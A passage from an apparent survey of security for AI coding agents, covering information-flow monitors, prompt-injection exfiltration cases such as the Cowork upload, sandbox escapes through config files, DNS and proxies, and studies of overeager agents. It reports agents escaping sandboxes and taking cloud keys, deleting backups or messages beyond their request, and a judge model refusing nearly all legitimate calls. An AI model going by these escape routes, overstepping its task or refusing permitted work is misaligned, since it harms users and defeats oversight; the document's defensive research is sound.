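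There is much less evidence for Sandlock's security than for ZTAC's. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of permitted and forbidden actions, and all ten came out as intended, but they didn't test Sandlock against a large set of attacks. Sandlock also trusts the software that runs the agent, while ZTAC assumes that an attacker controls that software. Common build and test tools did run unmodified under Sandlock once they had access to their temporary folders.

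Complete coverage is difficult even for a monitor with a narrower purpose. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a monitor that can force all of a tool's network traffic through one gate. The monitor still misses effects that don't use the network, such as a change to a shared file that another program then acts on.

### Labels that follow the data

Like the credential broker, a monitor that checks each request separately can let the agent read customers' details in the shop's logs and then post them in a comment. To catch this sequence, the monitor has to track where information came from.

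Information-flow control does so with labels. One part of a label records who may read the data, and another records whether its source is trustworthy. When a program combines data, the result takes on the restrictions of everything that went into it. For example, if Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a report based on both:

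{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

The monitor lets data leave only if every recipient is in that set. For actions that need protection from prompt injection, it also requires that only trusted sources influenced the decision. In the shop, an agent that had read private logs couldn't post on the public issue tracker without an exception.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called ActiveSecHarness, whose labels have four levels of trust (trusted, sanitized, derived and untrusted) and two of sensitivity (public and sensitive). Cleaning up a suspicious text can improve its trust level, but a sensitive text becomes public only if the secret is removed or a person authorizes the change. A ledger keeps a label for each file, so one agent can't pass a secret to another by saving it to disk.

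The evaluation of ActiveSecHarness used twelve harmful sequences of five steps each and twelve legitimate ones. A policy that judged each step separately missed four of the harmful sequences. A crude lock, which stopped the agent from changing anything once it had read untrusted or sensitive material, caught all twelve but also blocked ten of the legitimate sequences. Most software tasks begin with a bug report, which is untrusted material, so the lock would make an agent nearly useless. ActiveSecHarness caught all twelve harmful sequences and blocked no legitimate ones. With so few sequences, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate extends down to 74%.

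This result depends on a relabelling step. When the agent summarises a bug report, the monitor changes the label from "untrusted" to "derived", which lets the agent edit code and run isolated tests but not use the network. But a summary can repeat an attacker's instruction, and because the new label allows edits, it doesn't stop the agent from writing harmful code into the project.

Hegelich and colleagues also compared fixed rules with a language model acting as judge. They asked a small model, with four billion parameters, to block or allow each of 132 attacks and 120 legitimate calls. It blocked every attack, but also 118 of the legitimate calls (98.3%). They caution that a frontier model would refuse far less legitimate work, so the result is evidence only against a small judge with a simple prompt. They object to larger models on principle, arguing that "a gatekeeper whose correctness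 is an empirical average is not a reference monitor."

The system's own fixed rules blocked 124 of the 132 attacks (93.9%) and none of the legitimate calls. With five more rules for gaps that the test had exposed, the system blocked all 132. The 93.9% is the better guide to how it would handle new attacks, because the added rules were tested on the same attacks that had exposed the gaps.

### Waiting to see what a command does

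Labels are harder to apply to a command shell, because the text of a command doesn't reliably show what it will do. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) runs the command first and judges its effects. It records which files and servers the command reads and keeps the command's file changes in a separate layer. When the command finishes, Flowsh applies the changes if the labels permit them and otherwise asks the user. It checks network requests before sending them, because they can't be undone once sent.

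Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that had to ask for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. But its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on office-style work and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. In a separate test with no approvals, none of the researchers' prompt-injection attacks succeeded.

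*Kairos* (2026) supports holding effects back in this way. A monitor can't fully determine where a request came from or what the user intended. If it can only allow or block the request, it has to err towards either blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

The main problem with labels is that they spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this spread in teams of agents working on more than 9,000 abstract tasks. They measured the share of tool calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. When four calls in a 20-call task were sensitive, this share was about 5 percentage points higher if messages went through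 a central agent than if agents were linked directly. Using more agents, or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, reduced the spread. No arrangement prevented it, so somebody still has to decide when to remove a label.

### How far the results can be trusted

Commey wrote both ZTAC and the attacks on it, and he used one small Python project for the whole evaluation. His work on the attack suite and the code exposed eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of them mismatches between a name and the object it refers to. In one, an approval covered the wording of a request but not the file behind it. In another, a rule protected the contents of a folder but not the folder's name. Commey fixed all eight and published his code and results. Ten of the 74 attacks reproduce incidents that other people had disclosed. The command sandbox stopped four of those ten, while ZTAC blocked seven and held three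 for review. He admits that the suite can't be complete and that "extending it kept finding new aliases", so an independent team would probably find more.

A monitor can also enforce the wrong policy perfectly, as the deliberately faulty contract in the PORTICO experiment showed. ZTAC allows access to any path in the workspace that its rules don't mention. The rules therefore have to name every kind of file that another tool might run, and Commey accepts that someone will have to keep that list current. He also accepts that path rules can't be used to determine whether an edit to a test is harmful, which requires a review of the change.

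The broken workflows may matter more to users. Commey replies that the failed commit works if the agent first selects the files explicitly. He calls the ban on starting other programs "blunt", but says that lifting it would require a guarantee that every program started ends with the request. Linux control groups can provide that guarantee. The earlier figures for the online shop give a rough limit on how many tasks a monitor can block and still be worth using. With the narrow cloud key, a misled or mistaken agent costs the developer an expected 2,000 dollars a year, and each unfinished task costs 200. Even a monitor that prevented all of that loss would be worth using only if it stopped fewer than 10 of the year's 50 tasks. Commey's seven workflows are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show whether ZTAC would meet that limit.

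Finally, ZTAC relies on the host's kernel to enforce its decisions but, like Sandlock, excludes kernel flaws from its threat model. To guard against such flaws, Wang and Zheng still consider a microVM the right choice for hostile code from many tenants. Combining a microVM with a monitor takes some care, because a broker on the host would normally detect only reads from a virtual disk. ZTAC's design may offer a way around this, because the agent in its cell already sends every file request to the broker. A microVM could replace the cell if the workspace stayed outside the microVM, but Commey has not tested this.

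## Can data leave without breaking the barrier?

Even a small coding job needs some openings in the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a microVM system for coding agents, lists the network, credentials and a way to return finished work, and points out that an agent can do harm through each. Preventing escapes may therefore do little to protect a user's valuable data if it is already inside the sandbox. Several tests and incidents from 2026 show how little it helps and what would have helped instead.

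### A request that came from the user

In the February phishing exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it, as a colleague might. Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

With so few runs, the true rate for this prompt could be from about 80% to nearly 100%. The success rate of phishing also depends on how many employees run what they receive. The observed rate is still far above the 0.1% for single injection attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, probably because of where the instructions came from. Anthropic's model-level defences are designed to detect conflicts with what the user wants, and an instruction from the user creates no such conflict. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

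A model that refused to send any credential anywhere would sometimes block developers who need to move a key to another service. A model also can't check who wrote an email it has never read.

Either a block on the outgoing connection or a file boundary around the credentials would have stopped the theft. Claude Code's sandbox provides only the block by default. An employee who believed the task was routine might have approved an exception to the block, which is a good reason to have both.

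After the exercise, the researchers shared the prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the researchers added to the thread a canary, a unique string that would reveal whether an agent had picked up the text.

### The right address and the wrong account

A network allowlist stops a leak only if the data is going to an address that isn't on it. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, demonstrated a leak through an address that had to be on the list. PromptArmor gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file with hidden instructions. Without asking for approval, Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers to Anthropic's own servers. The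 instructions included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, so the document went to that account.

PromptArmor used one of Anthropic's smaller models for this demonstration, but in a separate test it also misled Opus 4.5, which is more resistant. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same weakness in Anthropic's chat product before Cowork existed, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged his report without fixing the problem. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, notes that Cowork restricted outgoing traffic to help prevent this kind of leak.

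Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude. The API's address was therefore on Cowork's egress allowlist, the list of network destinations that confined code may contact. The filter matched the request's destination to the list but didn't check the key inside the request, which was the only thing that identified the account. Anthropic's servers accepted the upload because the key was valid and uploading files is a normal use of the API. Anthropic writes that the sandbox worked perfectly and the data was still exfiltrated.

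Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API and checks whose token each request carries. The rule changed from

allow if destination ∈ allowlist

to

allow if destination ∈ allowlist and request's token = this session's token

A request with the attacker's key now fails the second condition. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because a request can be clearly identified as coming from Cowork only there. At the server, it looks like any other customer's request. But an agent with full control of the guest system might be able to tamper with the proxy. The cloud company Vercel runs its sandbox's firewall on the host to avoid this.

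The more useful lesson Anthropic draws from the leak is that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function behind that address. By allowing its own API, Anthropic had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. It also treats the leak as a warning about custom components, since it had written the original filter itself. That lesson fits the case poorly because the filter did what its designers intended, a mature product with the same list would also have let the files through, and the repair was more custom code.

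### How much a list grants

An ordinary allowlist grants a lot of access. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in restricted environments, uses a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web, plus the address of the agent's own vendor. A proxy blocks every other domain, and a firewall rejects traffic that doesn't go through the proxy. This setup is strict by current standards, but some entries cover every subdomain of a name, and others cover services where many unrelated customers have accounts, such as GitHub's registry of container images. To tell whether data could leave, someone would have to work out what a stranger could receive at the domains each entry covers.

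Checking the account doesn't help much on a site where people post publicly. The online shop's agent could still put customers' details in a public comment under the developer's own account, so the developer also has to restrict what the agent may do or write there.

Some sandboxes can restrict individual requests as well as hosts. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, explains that Vercel's firewall normally reads only the unencrypted start of a connection, which names the host, so a plain entry on its allowlist permits any request to that host. For selected addresses, an operator can have the firewall decrypt each request and check its path and method before adding a credential. The agent might then be able to submit results to a service but not read anything else from it.

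Operators can also change Vercel's rules during a task. The shop's developer could let the sandbox download packages during set-up, then close that route before the agent reads the bug report. The developer would have to keep the route to the code-hosting site open, or reopen it later, for the agent to submit its fix.

### When an approved server passes data on

Data can also leave through a server that the filter has approved. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that the security start-up AIR published in October 2026. The confined agent contacted only an approved server, but AIR found that the way servers handle digital certificates, the files used to verify a computer's identity, could make that server contact one controlled by the attacker and pass information to it. The firewall's design did not account for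 data travelling beyond the address on the request.

Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, said Vercel had told his team that it needed time and that it was unclear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately reply to Smalley. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. The flaw is probably harder to fix than Cowork's was, because Anthropic ran both the proxy and the service behind it, while Vercel doesn't run the servers its customers approve.

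Vercel had paid attention to the network. Tuttle had warned in August that isolation without control of outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences". A week later, Vercel (2026) offered up to a million dollars in total to researchers who could break its sandbox, through either the Firecracker microVM or the firewall. Its chief technology officer had recently used a model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model mapped the guest kernel and wrote a program to search for bugs, but did not escape. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the microVM is secure, but AIR's leak didn't require breaking the microVM.

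Other leaks have used traffic whose risk was overlooked. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A sandbox that blocks other connections may still allow these lookups, and a lookup sends text chosen by the program to outside servers. Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter* describes a leak through DNS lookups from an AWS sandbox that runs code for chatbots. According to VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, AWS decided against a permanent code fix and instead changed its documentation to state that the "Sandbox" mode permits lookups. It recommends a different mode to customers who need stricter isolation.

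Data can leave a sandbox even when no attacker is involved. *Tracekit Box* recounts OpenAI's September 2026 report that one of the company's research agents had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot from a training sandbox.

An allowlist can fail even when it is empty. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug, since patched, in which Anthropic's software did not properly enforce its network limit if the user had listed no permitted domains. Users who wanted to block everything could therefore have less protection than those who had allowed one site.

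An approved service can also have an exploitable flaw. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how internal OpenAI models escaped an evaluation sandbox through a vulnerable package proxy, which was on the sandbox's allowlist (GitLab, 2026). The intrusion then reached internal systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the agent took datasets and cloud keys. Because the victim was an outsider, Prasakis wants his network boundary to stop attacks on others as well as leaks. GitLab warns that build servers and hosted sandboxes have the same structure because they also run code behind a list of approved addresses.

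### What each position predicts

The table lists four of these cases alongside the measures that the opposing sides recommend. The entries are judgements about which measures would have stopped each leak.

| Case | Stronger virtual machine | Credentials out of reach | Destination allowlist | Check on account and operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing exercise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cowork upload | No | No | No | Yes |
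| Vercel certificate flaw | No | For credentials, not for files | No | Unclear |
| DNS lookups from the AWS sandbox | No | For credentials, not for files | Only if it covers lookups | Only if it covers lookups |

If "hard barrier" means only a virtual machine, every row in the table is evidence against relying on it. But Anthropic includes the network rules in its barrier, and the phishing exercise is good evidence for that broader version, because a fixed network rule would have stopped an upload that Claude carried out in nearly every run.

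Engineers who start with the agent's authority expect losses through valid permissions. The phishing exercise also supports their view, but the Cowork leak fits it less well. Cowork already kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, which didn't help because the attacker supplied another key. A narrower token of the agent's own wouldn't have helped either. The fix worked by controlling whose authority the agent could use, which required a component in the path of every request to enforce this.

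Those who favour a single control point predict the Cowork leak best. The filter approved a name, but the effect depended on the account behind it, much as Commey's misleading paths led to the wrong files. The Vercel flaw is a harder case for them because a monitor beside the sandbox controls only the first connection, a limit they acknowledge. *Airlock* checks every file and network operation against the user's policy but excludes misuse of authorized remote services from its guarantees. In Commey's design, the agent reaches its language model through the broker, so the model provider's API is a permitted destination. The two attacks that got past his system hid a secret in permitted traffic.

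### Data hidden in permitted traffic

Even if a monitor checks the destination, account and operation of each request without error, the agent still chooses which permitted requests to make, and an outsider who can observe those choices may learn something from them. This is a form of Lampson's confinement problem.

If an agent can choose among *k* acceptable requests, each choice can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of information. With 16 options, that is 4 bits. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 symbols contains 240 bits, so 60 requests could carry it. A one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits and would take 2 million requests. Tight rules can therefore protect large files fairly well but keys much less, which is a reason to keep keys out of the sandbox even when the monitor is strict. If the agent may write free text, as in a comment or a patch, one message can hold the whole key.

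Companies already scan outgoing messages for sensitive content. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) explains that this works when the leak has a recognisable pattern, but that a hijacked agent may send data through a legitimate encrypted API. The paper's design instead checks whether the agent should have performed the read or the upload at all. This is a better check, but it only works if someone knows what the task required.

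### Measuring leaks separately from escapes

A developer choosing network rules needs to know how often an agent doing ordinary work leaks data through a route it is allowed to use, but benchmarks that test sandbox boundaries often measure something else. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes SandboxEscapeBench, which plants known weaknesses in containers and has shown that capable models can exploit them. SandboxEval checks for data leaks and unwanted network access, but it tests the software that runs AI evaluations.

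Incident records will probably understate these leaks. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. Researchers would do better to plant secrets, as with the canary on Slack, and check whether the secrets reach accounts the researchers control.

Researchers could keep the sandbox and the tasks the same and vary only the rules for outgoing traffic. One group of agents would have a destination allowlist, a second would also have an account check, and a third would have both plus limits on operations. They would test each group with and without credentials inside the sandbox. The harmful instructions should sometimes come from a document and sometimes from the user, since the phishing exercise suggests that models resist the two very differently. The researchers would also have to count completed tasks, because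 a rule that blocks all traffic would prevent leaks but could also stop the agents from doing their work.

Such a test needs many runs. If 25 runs produced no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 runs without a leak to show that the rate is below 1%, and that result would apply only to the attacks tested. Vercel's contest is a useful model in one respect, because it defined breaks of the microVM and of the firewall separately. But a contest measures whether skilled people can find a flaw, and its results are of little use for estimating how often an agent would leak data in a normal week.

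If the account check removed nearly all the leaks and few tasks failed, most developers could do without further controls. If secrets still leaked through comments and patches, finer network rules would help little, and developers would have to decide which data the agent should be able to read.

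## Can a confined agent affect the host through the files it writes?

An agent can also cause harm outside its sandbox without sending anything over the network, through the files that the user takes out. When the online shop's agent finishes its fix, the developer opens the project folder on the host in an ordinary code editor. The designers of older sandboxes assumed that recipients would treat a program's output as data, but a code editor also acts on some of it.

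When a developer opens a project, the editor may run the project's copy of Python to find out its version. It also runs the version-control program Git to see which files have changed, and Git applies settings stored with the project. Some projects contain tasks that run when the folder opens, or hooks, which are commands a tool runs automatically at set moments, such as the end of an agent's turn. Developers have long used such settings to build and test code. These helper programs normally run on the host with all the user's permissions, and the agent can often change the files they depend on.

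Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), of the security company Pillar, spent several months testing four products: Cursor and Google's Antigravity, which are code editors with built-in agents, and OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which are agents that developers run from a command line. In almost every case, the agent could affect the host without breaking its sandbox, by writing something that a trusted program outside would use. Their report, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, divides a sandbox's boundary into three layers: what the agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those writes.

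### Seven findings

Pillar published seven findings in July 2026.

| Weak point | Product | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox profile that allowed anything not listed | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
| Tasks that the editor ran automatically | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
| Hooks that the editor ran automatically | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Git settings in an unusual place | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
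| The project's copy of Python | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
| A "safe" Git command | Codex | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Docker's background service | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Only Cursor treated it as a flaw to fix |

Pillar sorts them into four types. The first is a block-by-exception profile. Antigravity's macOS sandbox permitted every operation that its developers hadn't listed as dangerous, which is safe only if the list is complete. An operating system has too many services and odd interactions to list every danger, and Pillar found some that let code run outside the sandbox. The remedy is to block everything by default and allow only what the agent needs, an approach Janus used in 1996. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI already worked this way.

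The next four rows are cases where configuration files could run code. The systems' designers had treated files in the workspace as harmless data, or had protected only some of the files that could start a program.

Cursor's hook flaw arose because the editor accepted hooks written in Claude Code's format but ran them without asking for a dedicated approval. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, recommends that Cursor treat these files as sensitive and ask about each command or, better, run hooks under the same sandbox rules as the agent's other commands.

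The Git flaw also came from a mismatch between a name and the object it refers to. Cursor protected Git's settings file under its usual name, but Git lets a project keep its settings elsewhere. In *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, Cohen (2026) proposes that the sandbox protect the settings wherever they are, and that the editor leave a repository created by an agent inactive until the user confirms it. Cursor had already fixed a closely related flaw in version 2.5, according to *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

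A list of folder names wouldn't have fixed the Python flaw, because the editor's Python extension recognises a Python installation by its contents. *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026) suggests turning off the automatic search or stopping the agent from changing the files that make up an installation. The second option would interfere with the work of coding agents, which routinely set up Python for projects.

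Antigravity's developers had protected several files in the editor's settings folder but missed one that can start commands. Adding that file to the blocklist would be easy, but Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, objects that "a blocklist only stops what someone remembered to write down". He wants the editor to stop automatically running configuration that an agent wrote.

Codex's flaw belongs to the third type, commands judged safe by name. Codex ran certain Git commands without asking because they normally only display information. But some options make these commands do more, so a product has to check the whole command, including its options and the settings it will use. OpenAI paid a bounty for the report and rated it high severity.

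The last type is a privileged local service, a program already running on the host with more permissions than the agent. The makers of all three affected products had assumed that limits on the agent's process would also limit what the agent could get other programs to do. Docker's background service takes requests over a local connection and can give a container access to the user's files. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) calls this a classic problem and cites Docker's advice that only trusted users should control the service. The agent sandbox tool it describes now blocks access to Docker by default and warns about the risk if the user turns it on.

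The three makers reacted differently to nearly the same report, as Lisichkin (2026) recounts in *One Docker socket to rule them all*. Cursor rated it high severity and fixed the problem. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because Codex denies such connections unless the user's profile allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reported the issue as resolved, which fits only Cursor's response. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for developers who never use Docker, but many projects need it, and their developers will be tempted to allow the connection.

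Running the whole agent in a microVM with no access to Docker on the host should contain the faults in the first and last two rows of the table. The four configuration flaws would remain for as long as the user's editor on the host opened the same folder.

### Before the user agrees to trust a folder

Claude Code had a related problem that didn't require the agent to write anything. It asks developers whether they trust a project folder when they first open it, but some project settings took effect before they answered. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, reported flaws of this kind for the security company Check Point. One let a project's code run before the user accepted the prompt, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists it as fixed in version 1.0.111. Another could leak the developer's Anthropic API key. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding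 Agents* gives its severity as 7.5 out of 10 and the fixed version as 2.0.65. Check Point warned that in a shared workspace, one stolen key could also let an attacker read, change or delete colleagues' files.

Anthropic's common fix was to read such settings only after the user agrees. It advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. Cursor's hook flaw shows how close the two problems are, because the hooks could come from either a malicious project or a file created by the agent. The flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-48124*, covers both cases.

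Adversa AI's *TrustFall* criticises Anthropic for fixing three such flaws individually in six months without reviewing the practice of letting projects supply settings. It also objects that a later version of the trust prompt dropped an explicit warning that a project's settings could run code. The warning matters because the fix leaves the decision to users, who need to know what they are agreeing to.

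The trust prompt also grants many permissions at once. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes how OpenAI separated some of them in Codex. Trusting a project no longer activates its hooks, and the user has to review the exact definition of each one. But the review doesn't cover the contents of any script the hook runs, a gap that also affected approvals in Commey's design. In Datadog's tests of both Codex and Claude Code, other project settings could still start code after the user trusted the folder and before they typed a request. Datadog, which is developing its own product to protect coding agents, advises developers to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment with no sensitive credentials.

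heise's *AI agents automatically execute git malicious code at startup* reports that the security company Manifold found some agents running commands from a project's Git settings at startup, outside the sandbox and without waiting for a prompt. The project has to arrive as a copied folder, for example from a shared drive, because an ordinary Git download doesn't include those settings. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports Manifold's recommendation that agents override the risky settings whenever they call Git in the background.

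### How serious are these flaws?

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity ratings. It considered the flaws hard to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google had not patched either flaw.

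Some public data suggests that the immediate risk is low. In June 2026, GCVE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) put the chance that anyone would exploit Cursor's hook flaw within 30 days at about 0.14%. Pillar published the details a month later, which may have made an attack more likely. For the Git flaw that Cursor fixed in February, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no exploitation and judged that attackers couldn't automate it. But CISA also judged that a successful attack could give them total control.

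Pillar answers that developers open other people's projects all the time and that the same pattern appeared in products from three companies. Cymulate's *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* had already described the same pattern earlier in 2026, in sandbox escapes from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. The official severity scores are also fairly high, at 7.7 out of 10 in both NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026), on Cursor's Python flaw, and NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026), on its Docker flaw. These scores mostly reflect how much damage a flaw allows and how hard it is to exploit, so they don't contradict a low estimate of how often anyone will exploit it.

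Attackers already persuade developers to trust malicious projects. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters got developers to download and trust a project, and the editor then ran one of its tasks. In another case, three malicious packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran each time the developer reopened the project. Neither attack required a confined agent to write the files, so they aren't direct evidence for Pillar's findings, but they weaken Google's argument that an attack is unlikely because the developer must first trust the project.

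Security researchers also attacked these products under stricter rules at the 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Berlin. Entrants had to attack a coding agent as it is commonly used, with its safety settings on, and just getting the model to misbehave didn't count. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that they demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

Pillar has a commercial interest in the dispute. It sells a product that monitors the point where a program on the host picks up an agent's files, and it announced in November 2026 that Vanta would acquire it. Google also has a reason to prefer a lower rating for flaws in its own product. Google's rating may be fair as a forecast of attacks this month, but it is a poor reason to leave the flaws in place, because a sandbox exists mainly to contain an agent that someone has misled.

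The added loss for the shop's developer depends on how often a misled agent gets the host to run a harmful file. Suppose this happens in one case out of ten, which is another invented figure. With the earlier 5% chance of a misled or mistaken agent and 500,000 dollars of value on the host, the expected loss is 5% × 10% × 500,000, or 2,500 dollars a year. That would double the total for the developer's best setup, a microVM with a narrow key, from 2,500 to 5,000 dollars. Even a perfect microVM wouldn't reduce the added loss if the host's editor still opened the shared folder.

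### Three remedies

One remedy is to protect the files that can start a program by blocking the agent's changes to them or holding those changes for review. This suits engineers who favour a single control point, since it already checks each write. Commey's system let no attack of this kind through, but it held most of them for review instead of blocking them.

A list of forbidden writes is hard to keep complete. Cursor's February repair didn't cover Git settings stored elsewhere. Vulners' *CVE-2026-25725* describes a similar gap in Claude Code's Linux sandbox, which left a settings file unprotected if it didn't exist when the session started. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2. Lisichkin thinks a list of permitted writes would be safer, but expects it to interrupt real work within a week.

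Another remedy is to run the helper programs under the agent's limits. If the agent can't read the developer's password store, a hook it wrote can't read it either. This extends the hard barrier to more programs and resembles the solution at Tymshare, where the compiler could switch to the customer's authority. The comparison fits better here than it did for the leaked cloud key, because an editor that runs an agent's hook uses permissions the agent lacks, which is much closer to the strict definition of a confused deputy. Checking the agent's permissions would therefore block access that checking the developer's permissions would allow.

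The drawback is that some helpers, such as a test that connects to a private database, need more access than the agent should have. The product's maker can also confine only the helpers it controls, not the developer's terminal, the company's test machine or the shop's servers, all of which may run the agent's code later.

A third option is to record who wrote each file. Pillar's product records what the agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it and whether anything ran as a result. Cohen and colleagues argue that this works without a list of dangerous files, and that all seven findings would have left such a record. The record only helps someone investigate afterwards, but an editor could use it to refuse to run anything an agent wrote until the user agrees. That would implement the fix Lisichkin prefers for Antigravity.

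Such records, like the labels in information-flow control, are complete only if every write passes through one component, which supports the case for a single control point. They also share the labels' main weakness. If an agent writes most of a project, nearly every file will be marked, and a developer who has to approve them all will learn little from each request. The record may also be lost when someone copies the project to another machine.

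Engineers who would rather limit the agent's authority have the clearest answer to the Docker finding, which is to withhold access to the Docker service unless a task needs it. Their approach helps less with configuration files, because the problem there comes from the agent's permission to edit the project.

Moving all the work into a separate sandbox and copying out only the result would remove many of these shared files, but the copying itself can be exploited. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw in Docker's copying commands that let a malicious container or sandbox write files outside the folder the user had chosen. The flaw also affected Docker's microVM sandboxes.

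*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* points out that researchers have not yet compared isolation designs and permission systems on a shared benchmark. A fair test of the three remedies would freeze each one on a set date and try it against flaws discovered later, so that nobody could have listed those flaws in advance. It would count the attacks that reached the host, the ordinary tasks that failed and the times the developer had to approve something. It should also follow the files beyond the editor, to the test machine and the build server. Confining the editor's own helpers would be the better choice if most harmful files ran through them. If most ran elsewhere, a record that stayed with each file would be more useful, provided that the machines receiving the files checked it before running them.

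## Can human approval cover what barriers miss?

Several of the defences described so far leave some decisions to the user. Commey's broker holds some requests for review, Microsoft's agent needs approval for every change, and coding tools ask before trusting a folder. A barrier can't separate wanted actions from unwanted ones when both need the same access. Suppose the shop's agent, while fixing the order history page, finds an old copy of the orders database and tries to delete it. The command and the permission are the same whether the copy is clutter or the only record of last year's sales, and only the developer knows which it is.

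Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar example, adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Approval requests have to come from software that can hold an action until the user answers, because an agent told to ask first may act without asking. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

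### How often agents exceed a request

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often agents overstep when no attacker is involved. They count an action as overeager if the request didn't authorize it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. In one test, a user asks for help tidying a folder that contains two junk files, two project files, and a backup with the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four products they tried deleted the backup.

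Stating in the request what the user has authorized can make an agent overstep much less often. In 76 scenarios, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in 17.1% without such a statement and in none with it. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied the files, the phrasing and other features.

In the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs, so the "up to 17.1%" that *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites for this result is not an upper limit. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model.

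*SNARE*, a follow-up by much the same group (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite ranking, so the evidence for asking is weaker than it looks. Agents overstepped in 19.5% of its 10,000 runs, and OpenHands was the worst of the same four products, at 36%. The follow-up deliberately favoured scenarios that had already caused trouble, and it counted any unrequested new or missing file as overstepping. Its rates therefore don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, and the ranking of the products remains open.

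*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* also states that none of the access-control papers it covers addresses unrequested actions. This is a little too strong, since one of them describes PORTICO, which blocks access that a task's contract doesn't include. But if the contract lets the agent delete files, PORTICO can't distinguish the deletions the developer wants from the ones they don't.

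### Do people read the prompts?

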